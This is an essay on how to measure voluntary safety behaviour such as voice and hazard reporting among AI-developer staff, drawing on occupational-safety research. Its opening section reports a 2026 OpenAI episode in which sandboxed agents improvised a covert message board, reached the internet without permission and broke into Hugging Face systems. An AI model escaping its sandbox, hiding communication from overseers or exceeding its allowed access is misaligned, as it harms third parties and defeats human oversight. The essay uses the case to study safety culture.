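# Discretionary Safety Behaviour by Employees at AI Developers and How to Measure It

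## What discretionary safety behaviour is and why it is measured

Discretionary safety behaviour is anything employees do for safety that their rules and assigned duties do not require. For example, an engineer might tell a colleague that a test result looks wrong, or propose a new safety rule. Occupational psychologists have long distinguished such acts from safety compliance, which means following the safety rules and procedures that apply to one's work. Much of their evidence comes from workplaces such as factories and mines, where written procedures cover much of the work. Companies that develop advanced AI are a harder case because much of their work is research, and often there is no procedure to comply with.

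An episode at OpenAI in 2026 illustrates the distinction. The company was training and testing agents, which are AI programs that carry out long computer tasks on their own. The agents ran in isolated virtual machines called sandboxes, and many were not permitted to reach the internet or one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised inside a shared store of software packages. The team also saw agents accessing the internet without permission.

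The technical report that OpenAI published alongside that post describes a second sighting. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to agents using the package store as a message board and as a route through the network, and the on-call staff advised that the test run did not have to stop. A week later the agents' traffic knocked the store offline. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, but the leaders in charge of the response were still unaware of the board and of the messages' significance. Testing resumed on 7 July. Between 11 and 13 July agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could, with hindsight, have triggered an earlier response. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, wrote more bluntly that the company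 missed warning signs and failed to act on them.

OpenAI does not say whether any rule obliged the May team to report what it saw, so we cannot tell whether a report would have been discretionary. If staff were required to report every case of unapproved internet access, a message to the security team would have been compliance, and keeping quiet would have been a breach. The same message would have been discretionary if no rule required it and reporting was nobody's assigned job. The June responders are easier to classify because investigating an alert was their duty. If one of them had also written to the company's alignment researchers (who study whether models act as their developers intend) to point out that agents in separate runs were communicating with each other, that would probably have been discretionary.

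Several narrower terms describe what can happen at such a moment. Safety voice means telling others about a perceived hazard in order to prevent harm. Safety silence means noticing a hazard and not telling anyone who could act, so a person who never saw the message board was not silent in this sense. Safety listening is how people respond when they are told about a hazard. OpenAI's account is equally consistent with the May team staying silent and with the team speaking up but meeting with poor listening. The term safety citizenship behaviour divides discretionary acts into finer categories, which include helping colleagues, speaking up, reporting violations and initiating change.

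An opportunity to act is an occasion on which a person noticed, or could have noticed, something worth raising. The number of opportunities is the denominator for any rate. Ten reports from a group that encountered twelve oddities is a much higher rate than ten reports from a group that encountered two hundred. The OpenAI case contains at least two opportunities, one in May and one in June, but people know about it because it ended badly. Staff on large training runs presumably see many strange things that come to nothing, and a fair measure has to count those occasions too.

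### What the rules at an AI developer cover

The most prominent safety rules at these companies are in their frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. The best known are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. A framework typically names a few dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and sets thresholds for them. It then describes how the developer will test for each capability and what safeguards must be in place once a model crosses a threshold.

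A framework commits the whole company, but fairly few people do the work it creates: those who run the evaluations, those who build safeguards and protect the model's weights, and the executives who decide on release. A researcher debugging a training run has other rules to follow, such as those on security and data access, but the framework may hardly affect their daily work. The researcher has to decide which anomaly in a log deserves a second look, whether to mention it and to whom, and whether to hold up a run that colleagues are waiting for. Much of this comes down to judgement, though it is hard to quantify how much.

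The incident happened during an activity that frameworks prescribe. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym to learn what its models could do and what safeguards they would need. The company stated in its report that it was still reviewing its processes for responding to alignment incidents during training and evaluation, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that staff in May and June had no settled procedure for agents that behave strangely. The practical reason for measuring discretionary behaviour is that rules cover only the hazards somebody foresaw. To judge whether a developer would catch an unforeseen hazard, an assessor has to find out what its employees do when no rule applies.

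### From good citizens to safety participation

The general idea is older than its use in safety. In the early 1980s Dennis Organ, a management researcher at Indiana University, and his doctoral students were studying the effects of job satisfaction and wanted a name for useful conduct at work other than productivity. They called it "organizational citizenship behavior". In 1988 Organ defined it as discretionary behaviour that the formal reward system does not directly or explicitly recognise and that, in the aggregate, helps the organisation function.

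Organ sorted this behaviour into five kinds: altruism (helping a particular colleague), courtesy (heading off problems for others), conscientiousness (going well beyond the minimum), civic virtue (taking part in the life of the organisation) and sportsmanship (putting up with imperfect circumstances without complaint). An engineer who knows a sandbox is leaky and says nothing could score well on sportsmanship, so general citizenship scales are a poor substitute for a measure of safety behaviour.

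The word "discretionary" was also a problem. By 1997 Organ had concluded that jobs were becoming too fluid to distinguish reliably between behaviour that was part of the job and behaviour "beyond the job", and he dropped both that condition and the one about rewards. Research jobs at AI companies are very fluid, so his concern applies strongly to them. At least one team has tried to adapt the concept to such work. In 2013 Kathryn Dekas and colleagues developed a new citizenship measure for knowledge workers, based on research at Google, and tested it on 300 people outside the company, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. It seemed to track job satisfaction better than the traditional scales did, but the team did not offer it as a definitive replacement.

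Griffin and Neal (2000), in *Perceptions of Safety at Work*, applied the distinction between required and voluntary work to safety by dividing safety performance into compliance and participation. *Safety Climate and Safety Behaviour* (Neal and Griffin, 2002) describes participation as behaviour that does little directly for a worker's own safety but helps to build an environment that supports safety. Its examples are joining voluntary safety activities, helping co-workers with safety-related issues and attending safety meetings. Participation is similar to discretionary safety behaviour but not identical, since an employer can make safety meetings compulsory.

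Their model runs in one direction:

safety climate → safety knowledge and safety motivation → compliance and participation

Safety climate is employees' shared perception of how much safety counts in practice. Griffin and Neal built it from perceptions of five things: management's values, safety communication, safety practices, safety training and safety equipment. Climate comes first in the chain, as an "antecedent" in their terms. Other factors, such as supportive leadership or a conscientious personality, can also be antecedents.

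The determinants, in the middle, are knowledge, skill and motivation. Neal and Griffin took from earlier work on job performance the claim that people differ in what they do only because they differ in these three things. To act safely, workers have to know how and see a point in it. Climate affects behaviour by changing these determinants. When managers visibly act on reported hazards, for example, staff learn what a hazard looks like and come to think that reporting is worth the effort.

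The chain ends with the two kinds of behaviour, compliance and participation. Griffin and Neal expected motivation to matter more for participation than for compliance, which makes sense if participation is largely a matter of choice. In *Validating a Safety Climate Model in Metal Processing Industries* (Braunger, Frank and colleagues, 2013), workers rated their agreement with "I always work according to safety rules, even under time pressures" for compliance, and with "I voluntarily attend safety trainings" for participation.

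Psychologists call the middle part of such a chain a mediator. If climate works through knowledge and motivation, climate and behaviour should be correlated overall, but the link should shrink or vanish among people with equal knowledge and motivation. Griffin and Neal's two studies, of Australian manufacturing and mining employees, supported mediation, and later tests have largely supported it too, though Braunger and colleagues also found direct links from climate to behaviour. One weakness of the design is that the same employees reported on both the climate and their own conduct, so someone in a generous mood could raise both scores.

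The model is useful mainly for diagnosis. Suppose the May team at OpenAI did keep quiet. If its members did not realise that agents leaving each other notes was a containment problem, the remedy is training. If they realised it but expected nobody to care, training would not help, because the problem is leadership or climate. Neal and Griffin also warn that feedback and incentives aimed only at compliance may make participation less attractive, which applies to any company that tightens its rules after an accident.

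A miner who skips a safety procedure may be the one who gets hurt, whereas those at risk from an AI developer's work are mostly outside the company, as Hugging Face was. Self-protection therefore gives the developer's staff less reason to act. The model may still hold at AI developers, but evidence from mines cannot establish whether it does.

### Culture, climate and psychological safety

People often use "safety culture" to mean several different things. Strictly, it is the set of shared values, assumptions and habits that shape how an organisation treats danger. Safety climate, which is narrower and changes more easily, is how employees perceive the priority of safety at a given time. Griffin and Curcuruto distinguish climate perceptions, which describe observable features of the workplace, from personal attitudes such as fatalism or scepticism, which are evaluations. For example, an employee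 who says "my manager looks into the hazards we report" is describing the climate, while one who says "accidents will happen whatever we do" is expressing an attitude.

Psychological safety, a term popularised by the management scholar Amy Edmondson, is the shared belief that one can question, admit error or disagree without being punished. The questions and disagreements need not concern safety. A research group in which even the newest hire freely corrects the director might still regard sandbox leaks as a nuisance for the infrastructure team. That group has high psychological safety but a poor safety climate. The reverse also happens, when everyone agrees that safety comes first but nobody dares to tell the boss that a favourite project is unsafe.

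Culture is the hardest of the three to measure. The safety researcher Frank Guldenmund set out a common model of it in 2000, with three layers. The core consists of basic assumptions about how things are, which people mostly hold without being aware of them. The middle layer consists of values, which show in the attitudes and perceptions that a climate survey can record. The outer layer consists of habits, documents and conduct that an outsider can see. Nobody can observe the core directly, so assessors work inwards from the surface, inferring shared values from what staff repeatedly do.

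Discretionary behaviour is better evidence for this purpose than compliance. A rule and the penalty for breaking it may fully explain why people comply, but they cannot explain why people act when no rule requires them to.

Inferring culture from behaviour still assumes that the assessor can rule out other explanations. Staff may write up hazards because a promotion committee rewards it. A few unusually conscientious people may produce most of the reports, in which case the record describes them rather than the organisation. Neal and Griffin note that conscientiousness predicted later participation. The behaviour also has to persist, since a burst of reports in the month after an accident may reflect a passing climate. Comparisons between teams assume that the teams had similar opportunities to act. A low count is especially hard to interpret because it may come from fear, indifference, poor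 detection or a quiet month.

This is also why measures of safety climate need to stay separate from measures of behaviour. Neal and Griffin complained that many climate questionnaires asked respondents whether they took part in safety activities, which mixes the supposed cause with its effect. If a developer's "culture score" already includes the number of concerns its staff raised, any correlation between the two is partly built in and isn't good evidence that culture affects whether staff raise concerns.

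### How to read a correlation and a meta-analysis

Most findings in this field are correlations, written r. The value of r describes how closely two measures follow a straight line, from −1 (one falls exactly along a line as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to +1 (both rise together exactly along a line). Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one measure that the line accounts for.

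*Expanding the Criterion Domain?* (Hoffman, Blair and colleagues, 2007) gives example correlations from research on Organ's five kinds of citizenship. Altruism and courtesy correlated at 0.66, so each accounts for about 44 per cent of the variation in the other. Job satisfaction and altruism correlated at 0.19, so each accounts for under 4 per cent. If both scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.19 means that about 56 in every 100 people with above-average satisfaction are also above average in altruism, compared with 50 if there were no relation and about 73 if the correlation were 0.66. Small correlations can matter across a large workforce, but you can infer very little about one person from them.

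A correlation does not show which measure influences the other, or whether a third factor influences both. It is also unreliable in small samples. A correlation of 0.5 across ten teams is compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.86, so it is not statistically significant despite its size. With 400 people, the range narrows to roughly 0.42 to 0.57. An AI company with a few dozen research teams is closer to the ten-team case when it compares teams.

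A meta-analysis addresses this by pooling many studies. The simplest kind averages their results, giving larger studies more weight. If one study of 50 people gives 0.40 and another of 450 gives 0.20, the pooled figure is (50 × 0.40 + 450 × 0.20) ÷ 500, or 0.22. Hoffman and colleagues started with 361 studies and kept the 112 that met their criteria, covering 41,650 people. At least two people coded each study. Because journals may prefer striking results, the team also included unpublished studies, which made up 42 of the 112. They found no significant difference between the published and unpublished studies.

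Some meta-analysts then correct for random error in the questionnaires, which makes a real relation look weaker than it is. They divide r by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means no random error. If both reliabilities are 0.8, an observed r of 0.20 becomes 0.25. Corrected and uncorrected figures are therefore not directly comparable. Pooling also does not fix a flaw that all the studies share, such as asking the same people about both cause and effect.

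Hoffman and colleagues also found that the five kinds of citizenship overlapped so much that a single general factor described them adequately. That factor was distinct from performance of the required job but strongly related to it, and the separate correlations with job performance ranged from 0.49 to 0.60. People's ratings therefore distinguish required from discretionary work much less sharply than the definitions do.

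## What occupational-safety research has found

Hoffman and colleagues' result raises the question of whether compliance and discretionary safety behaviour are really separate. Safety researchers have mostly treated them as separate, with some reason, since they seem to have partly different causes. There is less evidence that discretionary behaviour prevents accidents, and very little of it comes from studies of research work.

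Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues (2009), in *Workplace Safety*, gathered the studies published up to September 2008 that linked a possible cause, such as personality or training, to safe behaviour or accidents. They started with more than 500 articles and kept 90 studies. They left out studies of driving, partly because many of these mix work journeys with private ones. The samples include steelworkers, coal miners, Swedish fishermen, hairstylists, nurses and infantry soldiers.

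Only about 15 of the 90 studies measured participation separately. In nearly all of those, employees rated their own conduct, and just one, a 2006 hospital study by Neal and Griffin, followed people over time. Most of this literature's findings on "safety behaviour" therefore concern compliance, or an overall score that combines it with participation.

### Whether compliance and discretionary behaviour are distinct

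Christian and colleagues largely followed Neal and Griffin's definitions of compliance and participation. Two raters independently sorted the studies' outcome measures into these and the other categories and agreed on about 94 per cent, so researchers can apply the definitions to questionnaires fairly consistently.

Applying these categories to a person is harder. Christian and colleagues point out that in many kinds of safety-related work, helping a co-worker is a required task for which people get extensive training. Dragging a colleague out of a burning building is part of a firefighter's job but would go far beyond an accountant's. Partly for this reason, they also kept a category for overall safety performance, which does not separate required from voluntary behaviour.

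An older scheme, published by Burke and colleagues in 2002, doesn't require deciding whether a behaviour was mandatory. It divides safety performance into using protective equipment, working in ways that reduce risk, communicating hazards and accidents, and exercising employee rights and responsibilities. Someone who reports a hazard scores under "communicating" whether or not a rule required the report. That makes scoring easier, but the score no longer shows what people do when no rule applies.

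The best argument for distinguishing participation from compliance is that they relate differently to their causes. In Griffin and Neal's original studies, participation was more strongly related to safety motivation than to safety knowledge, while compliance was more strongly related to knowledge. If the two were the same behaviour, the same cause should have had the stronger relationship with both. Clarke's 2006 meta-analysis of research on safety climate found that climate predicted safety behaviour in general, but participation in particular. These differences of degree justify measuring the two separately, but they don't show that a person who is careless about rules can be relied on to speak up, or the reverse.

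### Six kinds of safety citizenship

"Participation" is still a broad term, covering everything from attending a meeting to reporting a colleague. Hofmann, Morgeson and Gerras (2003), in *Climate as a moderator of the relationship between leader-member exchange*, divided discretionary safety behaviour into six kinds, and most later work on safety citizenship uses their list. Their questionnaire has 27 items, each rated from 1 (never) to 5 (frequently).

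| Kind | What a typical item asks about | Number of items | Family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping | Helping others with their safety responsibilities | 6 | Affiliative |
| Stewardship | Acting to protect colleagues in a risky situation | 5 | Affiliative |
| Whistleblowing | Reporting crew members who break safety procedures | 5 | Affiliative |
| Civic virtue | Keeping up with changes in safety policy | 3 | Affiliative |
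| Voice | Raising safety concerns during planning | 4 | Challenging |
| Initiating change | Trying to change how a job is done to make it safer | 4 | Challenging |

"Whistleblowing" here means reporting a colleague who breaks the rules, which is narrower than the usual meaning. An engineer who tells a regulator that the company's own rules are inadequate does not fit the sample item.

The last column of the table comes from general management research, which distinguishes affiliative acts, which are cooperative and keep existing arrangements working, from challenging acts, which aim to change them. Whistleblowing counts as affiliative because it upholds the current rules. Hofmann and colleagues proposed this grouping but published no statistical test of it.

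For *Safety citizenship behavior (SCB) in the workplace*, Curcuruto, Conchie and Griffin (2019) collected questionnaires from 1,065 employees of a British construction company, an Italian chemical plant, a Russian tobacco factory and a Swiss pharmaceutical plant. Response rates at the four sites ranged from 74 to 90 per cent. After removing respondents with very unusual patterns of answers, they had 1,011 left.

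They then used confirmatory factor analysis, which checks how well a proposed grouping of questions reproduces the correlations in people's answers. They measured fit with the CFI, which reaches 1 when the match is perfect, and the RMSEA, which measures the remaining error. They treated a CFI of 0.90 as acceptable and an RMSEA of up to 0.08 as reasonable. A model with a single factor behind all the answers fit poorly, with a CFI of 0.753 and an RMSEA of 0.159. A model with the six kinds grouped into two families fit much better, with a CFI of 0.912 to 0.954 and an RMSEA of 0.067 to 0.084 across the four countries.

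A model with six separate kinds and no families fitted almost exactly as well, but the team preferred the two-family model because it is simpler. It uses seven numbers to describe how the six kinds relate to one another, while the model without families uses 15 correlations. The two-family model scored better by 6.7 to 7.2 points on the AIC, a standard index that rewards fit and penalises complexity. Differences of that size correspond to odds of roughly 30 to 1 in each country. That is decent support, though in two of the four countries the difference fell just short of 7, the threshold the team had set for a substantial difference.

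This may not contradict Hoffman and colleagues' finding that one general factor was enough for Organ's five kinds of citizenship, because Organ's list includes nothing like voice or initiating change. One of the five, sportsmanship, means not complaining, which is close to the opposite of both. A single factor may well describe the affiliative acts. Curcuruto and colleagues' questionnaire also contained no compliance items, so their result shows how discretionary acts group among themselves but not how far they differ from compliance.

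The two families give an assessor a reason not to rely on a total score. Of the 27 items, 19 are affiliative and eight are challenging. Suppose everyone in a research group answers 5 to all the affiliative items and 1 to all the challenging ones. The group's average is (19 × 5 + 8 × 1) ÷ 27, or about 3.8 out of 5, which looks healthy even though nobody in the group ever raises a concern during planning or tries to make the work safer.

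### When employees see safety as part of the job

Hofmann and colleagues mainly wanted to know why some employees treat such acts as part of their job while others see them as extras. Psychologists call these beliefs role definitions. The researchers studied them together with leader–member exchange, the quality of the working relationship between a leader and a particular subordinate. A subordinate who gets trust and support from a leader tends to feel obliged to give something back, and can do so by taking a broader view of the job.

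The researchers' idea was that the climate of the group determines what people give back. In statistical terms, climate is a moderator, meaning that it changes the strength of a relation between two other things. A simple version of such a model is

D = b₀ + b₁L + b₂C + b₃(L × C)

where D is how far a person regards safety citizenship as part of the job, L is the quality of the relationship with the leader and C is the safety climate. One extra unit of L raises D by b₁ + b₃C, so if b₃ is positive, a good relationship has more effect where the climate is better. Hofmann and colleagues found a pattern of this kind. Where the safety climate was positive, people with good relationships to their leader took a broader view of their safety role. Where the climate was less positive, a good relationship made no such difference. People with broader role definitions also did more of the acts in question.

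At an AI developer, the equivalent might be two research leads whose staff like them equally. One asks about odd agent behaviour in every review, and the other asks only about benchmark scores. If the finding carries over, both groups will want to repay their lead, but only the first will do so by investigating anomalies. The second may instead try to get the next run out faster. A general measure of how much staff trust their manager would miss this difference.

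The finding also makes discretionary behaviour harder to ask about, because employees in a good safety climate may see an act as part of their job even when no rule requires it. The act is still discretionary, and this belief is one reason they do it. An assessor who asked staff "do you go beyond your job for safety?" could therefore get lower scores from the groups with the broadest sense of responsibility.

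Helping and speaking up respond differently to whether employees see them as part of the job. *In-Role Perceptions Buffer the Negative Impact of Low LMX on Helping* (Van Dyne, Kamdar and Joireman, 2008) reports two field studies of general citizenship behaviour, not safety specifically. A poor relationship with the leader reduced helping less when employees saw helping as part of their job. A good relationship increased speaking up more when they saw speaking up as part of their job. On this evidence, a company that writes "raise concerns" into every job description should expect the most from teams whose leaders get on with their staff, and might get little from the teams where problems are most likely to stay hidden.

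*Employee perspectives on safety citizenship behaviors and safety violations* (2017) found that whether employees saw discretionary safety activities as part of their role predicted situational violations of rules but not routine ones. Situational violations are those the organisation provokes, for instance by supplying the wrong tools. Routine violations depend on how much mental energy a person has, as when somebody tired takes a shortcut. In a second study, participation in discretionary safety activities accounted for at least part of the link between role definitions and situational violations.

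A plausible reason is that people who feel responsible for safety get the tools fixed, which leaves less reason to break the rule. For example, a slow approval system might tempt researchers to run agents outside the approved sandbox. An engineer who voluntarily speeds the system up makes it easier for everyone else to comply. If so, a developer's compliance record partly reflects its employees' discretionary behaviour, not only enforcement.

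### Why some people act and others do not

Speaking up also seems to have different causes from helping. Conchie reported in 2013 that intrinsic motivation, or doing something because it seems worthwhile in itself, drove challenging acts but not affiliative ones. In research on citizenship more generally, people who were open to experience and extroverted did more challenging acts, while conscientious and agreeable people did more affiliative ones. Confidence in one's ability to take on a wider role also predicted challenging acts. Curcuruto and colleagues, who review these results, treat them as evidence that the two families should be studied separately.

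A 2018 study by Curcuruto and Griffin at a multinational chemical company is more useful for diagnosis because it traces two routes from team climate to behaviour. One ran through emotional commitment to the organisation and led to stewardship. The other ran through psychological ownership, a feeling that the safety programme is partly one's own, and led to voice. A developer could therefore have staff who are devoted to the company and look after one another but regard safety as the safety team's responsibility, and a survey of loyalty or morale would not reveal this.

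Loyalty to the organisation may still matter. In *Understanding safety culture and safety citizenship through the lens of social identity*, Tear analysed survey data from 1,427 air traffic workers, testing models on one part of the data and checking them on another to guard against chance patterns. Safety culture was linked to safety citizenship partly through how strongly people identified with their organisation, and partly through how strongly they thought their colleagues did. The second route mattered more for people who identified strongly themselves.

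Identifying with the company could make employees at an AI developer either more or less likely to raise safety concerns. Many of them presumably identify strongly with the company's mission. Those who understand the mission as making AI safe could feel encouraged to speak up, while those who understand it as reaching some capability before a competitor could see raising a concern as disloyal. Air traffic organisations probably have less of this ambiguity, since few people join one to beat a competitor.

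### Whether safe behaviour predicts accidents

Accidents are hard to predict. Christian and colleagues note that they are rare in most workplaces, and that most people have none while a few have several. A careless team can also go years without an accident through luck. In Christian and colleagues' model, climate and personality affect accidents only through behaviour, so they expected climate to be fairly weakly related to accidents. But shared safety climate had the strongest association with accidents and injuries of anything they examined. Knowledge and motivation had the strongest associations with behaviour, followed closely by climate.

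This is hard to reconcile with Clarke's meta-analysis of 28 studies, which found no statistically significant relation between climate and injuries. One likely reason for the difference is that Christian and colleagues separated an individual's view of the climate from a group's shared view. They counted a measure as group-level only if the study showed that members largely agreed with one another or collected its data at group level. People in a group will probably agree that safety matters there only if something visible has convinced them, such as a supervisor who stops work. An individual's answer also reflects temperament and mood, which have less to do with whether anyone gets hurt.

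The group results have their own weakness because some of the samples are tiny. One study of climate and accidents in the chemical industry covered ten organisations, and another covered eight Finnish wood-processing plants. Pooling the studies helps, but a ranking that depends on many this small could change as larger ones appear.

Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, examined whether studies also disagree because they count injuries over different periods, define injuries differently, or use climate questionnaires that leave out relevant topics or include irrelevant ones. Timing matters because injuries can affect how staff rate the climate. If researchers survey staff today and count last year's injuries, a bad accident may already have lowered the ratings. The counts are also doubtful, since up to two thirds of injuries may go unreported.

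All of this evidence concerns climate, and there is much less evidence that discretionary behaviour itself prevents accidents. Of the 90 studies in Christian and colleagues' list, only four measured participation and accidents in the same sample. Neal and Griffin's hospital study comes closest to properly testing the order of events, because it measured staff more than once. It covered 135 individuals and 33 work groups, and took accident figures from hospital records. A group's climate predicted its members' later safety motivation, which predicted their later behaviour. Griffin and Neal's model requires this sequence, which a single survey cannot show. But with 33 groups, a correlation between behaviour and accidents would have to reach about 0.34 to be significant, so a modest real effect could easily go undetected.

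A 2015 study by Curcuruto, Conchie and two colleagues gives the most specific result. Challenging acts predicted near misses and injuries serious enough to cause lost working time, while affiliative acts predicted minor accidents and property damage. This may be because steadying a colleague's ladder prevents a small accident today, while getting the ladder replaced may prevent a serious one next year. If the pattern holds elsewhere, an AI developer should pay most attention to voice and initiating change, because its worst potential accidents are large.

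The near-miss figure needs more care because a company usually learns about a near miss when somebody reports it, and people who speak up often will also report more near misses. The measures of speaking up and near misses may then be related because they partly record the same behaviour. Lost-time injuries are less affected, since an absent worker is harder to overlook.

Kath, Marks and Ranney also studied voice in *Safety Climate Dimensions, Leader-Member Exchange, and Organizational Support*. They looked at upward safety communication, the freedom employees feel to raise safety concerns with their supervisors. They cite an earlier study by Hofmann and Morgeson that related this freedom to adverse safety events, but it had only 49 participants, all group leaders in manufacturing. Kath and colleagues surveyed 548 rail workers to find out what makes people feel free to speak, testing their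 relationship with their leader and the organisation's support alongside safety climate.

### What carries over to AI developers

Staff at AI developers have less need to protect themselves than steelworkers do, a difference that matters most for the findings on compliance. Participation by definition does little for the worker's own safety in any industry, so it must come mostly from obligation to a leader, commitment to colleagues or a sense of ownership. People in research groups have those motives too, though they may be weaker when the people at risk are strangers rather than colleagues nearby.

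The air traffic workers in Tear's study are a closer match to employees at AI developers, since their mistakes endanger passengers rather than themselves. But procedures govern their work far more tightly than they govern AI research, so the comparison holds only partly.

Measures of safety climate need new content as well as new wording to suit AI developers. Christian and colleagues define an individual's perception of safety climate in terms of policies and practices that affect personal well-being at work. A questionnaire based on that definition could give an AI developer an excellent score because its offices are comfortable and its staff feel looked after, regardless of the risks its models create for other people. Burke and colleagues' definition of safety performance is easier to apply to AI developers because it already covers the health and safety of clients, the public and the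 environment.

Communication between teams is another gap in the research. Christian and colleagues list "boundary management", which is how well a work group communicates about safety with people outside it, as a component of safety climate, but they found no study that had examined it. This component arguably mattered most in the OpenAI episode, because knowledge of the agents' message board had not reached the leaders in charge of the July response.

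Few of the studies sampled people whose work resembles research. The closest in Christian and colleagues' list is a study of 920 people in university laboratories, which related safety climate to participation, but its respondents included technicians and janitors as well as faculty. In Curcuruto and colleagues' four-country sample of more than a thousand respondents, about 16 people worked in research and development at the Italian plant and about 26 worked in chemical laboratories at the Swiss plant.

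A miner generally knows what a dangerous roof looks like, so whether the miner mentions it depends largely on motivation. An AI researcher looking at a strange log may not be able to tell whether it shows a hazard, a bug or neither. Knowledge could therefore matter more for discretionary behaviour at an AI developer than it did in the factories and mines Griffin and Neal studied. If so, a low rate of reporting at an AI developer would be weaker evidence of indifference or fear than the same rate in a mine.

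The accident results transfer least well. There are too few frontier AI developers, and so far too few serious accidents, for anyone to repeat these correlations across companies. The chemical industry has had a similar problem with explosions and toxic releases, which are much rarer than cuts and falls and have different causes. Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Leading and lagging*, therefore studied process-safety incidents at chemical plants separately from injuries to individual workers. An AI developer could likewise track smaller containment failures, such as agents reaching networks they should not, because these happen often enough to measure and resemble the accidents it most wants to prevent.

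## Deciding what counts when research has no fixed procedure

To count discretionary safety behaviour, an assessor takes everything employees did for safety and subtracts what their rules and duties required. This is mostly manageable in a factory with written procedures, but in exploratory research there may be very little to subtract. Suppose a researcher is trying out a training method new to the company and spends an afternoon checking whether it makes the model more deceptive. No rule required the check, so it seems discretionary. But the researcher's job is to find out what the method does, so a manager could fairly say the check was just part of doing that job well.

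The measure is useless if it counts every act that no written rule requires, because almost all careful research would then be discretionary, and a company could raise its score by deleting rules. It is also useless if it treats "do good research" as covering everything a researcher does, because nothing could then go beyond the job. The assessor therefore has to choose a baseline, preferably before seeing any of the acts, because it is easy to shift the baseline afterwards towards the answer they hoped for.

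### How much of a role an employer can write down

Griffin, Neal and Parker (2007), in *A New Model of Work Role Performance*, argue that how fully a job can be specified in advance depends on uncertainty, which is high when the inputs, processes or outputs of the work are hard to predict. An employer can list the tasks, procedures and standards in a job description when uncertainty is low, but when it is high nobody can anticipate every contingency, so part of the role has to emerge as people do the work.

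They therefore divide performance into three kinds. Proficiency is meeting requirements that an employer can set down in advance. Adaptivity is coping with changes to the work and supporting them. Proactivity is acting on one's own initiative to anticipate or start a change. In their running example, a hospital nurse shows proficiency by giving patients their medication, adaptivity by coping well with a new procedure for giving it, and proactivity by creating a safer way of giving it. Each kind can concern the nurse's own tasks, the team or the whole hospital, which makes nine categories.

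Under their definitions, proficient behaviour can be either discretionary or required. Helping a colleague counts as proficiency because teams usually expect it, even where no job description mentions it. This is useful because the word "discretionary" tends to confuse whether anyone required an act with whether the person started something new. An engineer whose job is to maintain sandboxes, and who devises a better one, is being proactive within the job. A researcher who stays late to help a colleague fill in a compulsory risk form has gone beyond the job without being proactive. Parker et al. (2006) likewise describe a growing view that people can do any part of their work, including core tasks, with more or less proactivity. Transformative Work Design (2017) describes a later review which found that the same three types accounted for most of 97 performance concepts.

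The evidence for the scheme is fairly good, at least for self-ratings. Griffin and colleagues had 491 supervisors in Australian state agencies rate their subordinates, and had 1,228 and 927 employees of two public-sector organisations rate themselves. A model with nine categories fitted the employees' answers far better than a model with one (a comparative fit index of 0.97 against 0.48 in one organisation, and 0.95 against 0.44 in the other). Supervisors separated the categories less clearly. In their ratings, proficiency and proactivity in a person's own tasks correlated at 0.65, compared with 0.44 and 0.15 in the two employee samples. Managers who think somebody is good at the core job apparently also credit them with initiative, so an assessor who relies on managers' ratings may have trouble measuring the two separately.

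People who were clear about what their role required were more proficient at their own tasks (standardised coefficients of 0.30 and 0.25), but role clarity had almost no relation to proactivity in those tasks (0.09 and −0.05). Confidence in one's ability to take on a wider role predicted proactivity much better (0.35 and 0.37). The results are correlational, but they suggest that clearer job descriptions would do little to encourage the kind of initiative that helps employees catch unforeseen hazards.

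Griffin and colleagues also compared self-ratings with outside evidence. Four staff from a central development unit rated the proactivity of 22 work units that did scientific testing, which is closer to research than most work studied in this literature. Their ratings correlated with the units' average self-ratings at 0.37 for proactivity towards the team and 0.48 for proactivity towards the organisation. Across 24 units, the number of suggestions per employee correlated at 0.36 with self-rated proactivity towards the team and at −0.12 with self-rated proactivity towards the organisation. With so few units, correlations of 0.36 and 0.37 are significant at the usual 5 per cent level only on a one-tailed test, which assumes beforehand that any relation is positive. Griffin and colleagues left to future research the claim that matters most for AI developers, that proactivity contributes more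 when the work is more uncertain.

### Who decides where the job ends

Employees disagree about what their jobs include. Morrison (1994), in *Role Definitions and Organizational Citizenship Behavior*, surveyed 317 clerical workers and found that they differed over which helpful behaviours were part of the job. These differences were related to how committed the workers were and to the social cues around them. The workers were also more likely to do what they saw as part of the job. Hofmann and colleagues later found the same for safety, and Wang, in a dissertation on citizenship behaviour, notes that a later meta-analysis had the same result. Clerical work is fairly well specified, so such disagreements are probably at least as common in a research group.

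Rank also affects what people count as part of the job. Perry (2013), citing Morrison, reports that supervisors define roles more broadly than their subordinates do. With the new training method, the research director would probably call the deception check part of the job, while the researcher might well call it an extra. Neither is mistaken, but an assessor who asks only directors will find less discretionary behaviour than one who asks only researchers.

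The most defensible baseline is what the rules and the person's assigned duties required, because two outsiders can check the same document. Assigned duties must include informal assignments, such as a manager's message asking someone to look into a strange run. Written duties at a research company may leave out much of the job, so the assessor should also record the team's expectations separately.

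### How chemistry and physics laboratories handle it

Chemists and physicists also improvise, because nobody can write a step-by-step procedure for an experiment that no one has run. But a laboratory can set rules for materials and equipment rather than for individual experiments. Whatever the experiment, a chemist handles toxic solvents in a fume hood and a physicist wears a radiation badge near the beam. An assessor can use these rules as a baseline even when the experiment itself is improvised.

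An AI developer could copy this by attaching rules to resources. It might require a second person's approval for any run in which agents can reach the internet, or for any copy of a model's weights that leaves the main cluster. These rules would cover less than the chemist's do, because the hazard can come from the model's own behaviour, and people know much less about that beforehand than about a solvent. Few people, for example, would have listed OpenAI's package store as dangerous equipment.

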